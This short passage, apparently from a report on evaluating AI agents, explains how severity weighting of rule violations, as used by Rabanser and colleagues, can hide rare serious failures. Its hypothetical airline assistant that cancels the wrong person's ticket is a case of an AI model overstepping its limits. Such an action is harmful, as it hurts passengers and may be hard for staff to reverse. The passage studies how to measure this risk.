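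Severity weighting counts serious mistakes more heavily than harmless ones. Rabanser and colleagues weight a rule violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on how serious it is. This is better than counting all failures equally, but it can still hide the worst ones. An assistant that commits a minor violation in 10% of runs and one that commits a major violation in 2.5% of runs both have a weighted risk of 0.025. The first might annoy passengers by quoting slightly wrong fees, while the second might cancel the wrong person's ticket. An airline choosing between them should count major violations separately and consider whether its staff could reverse the damage in time.
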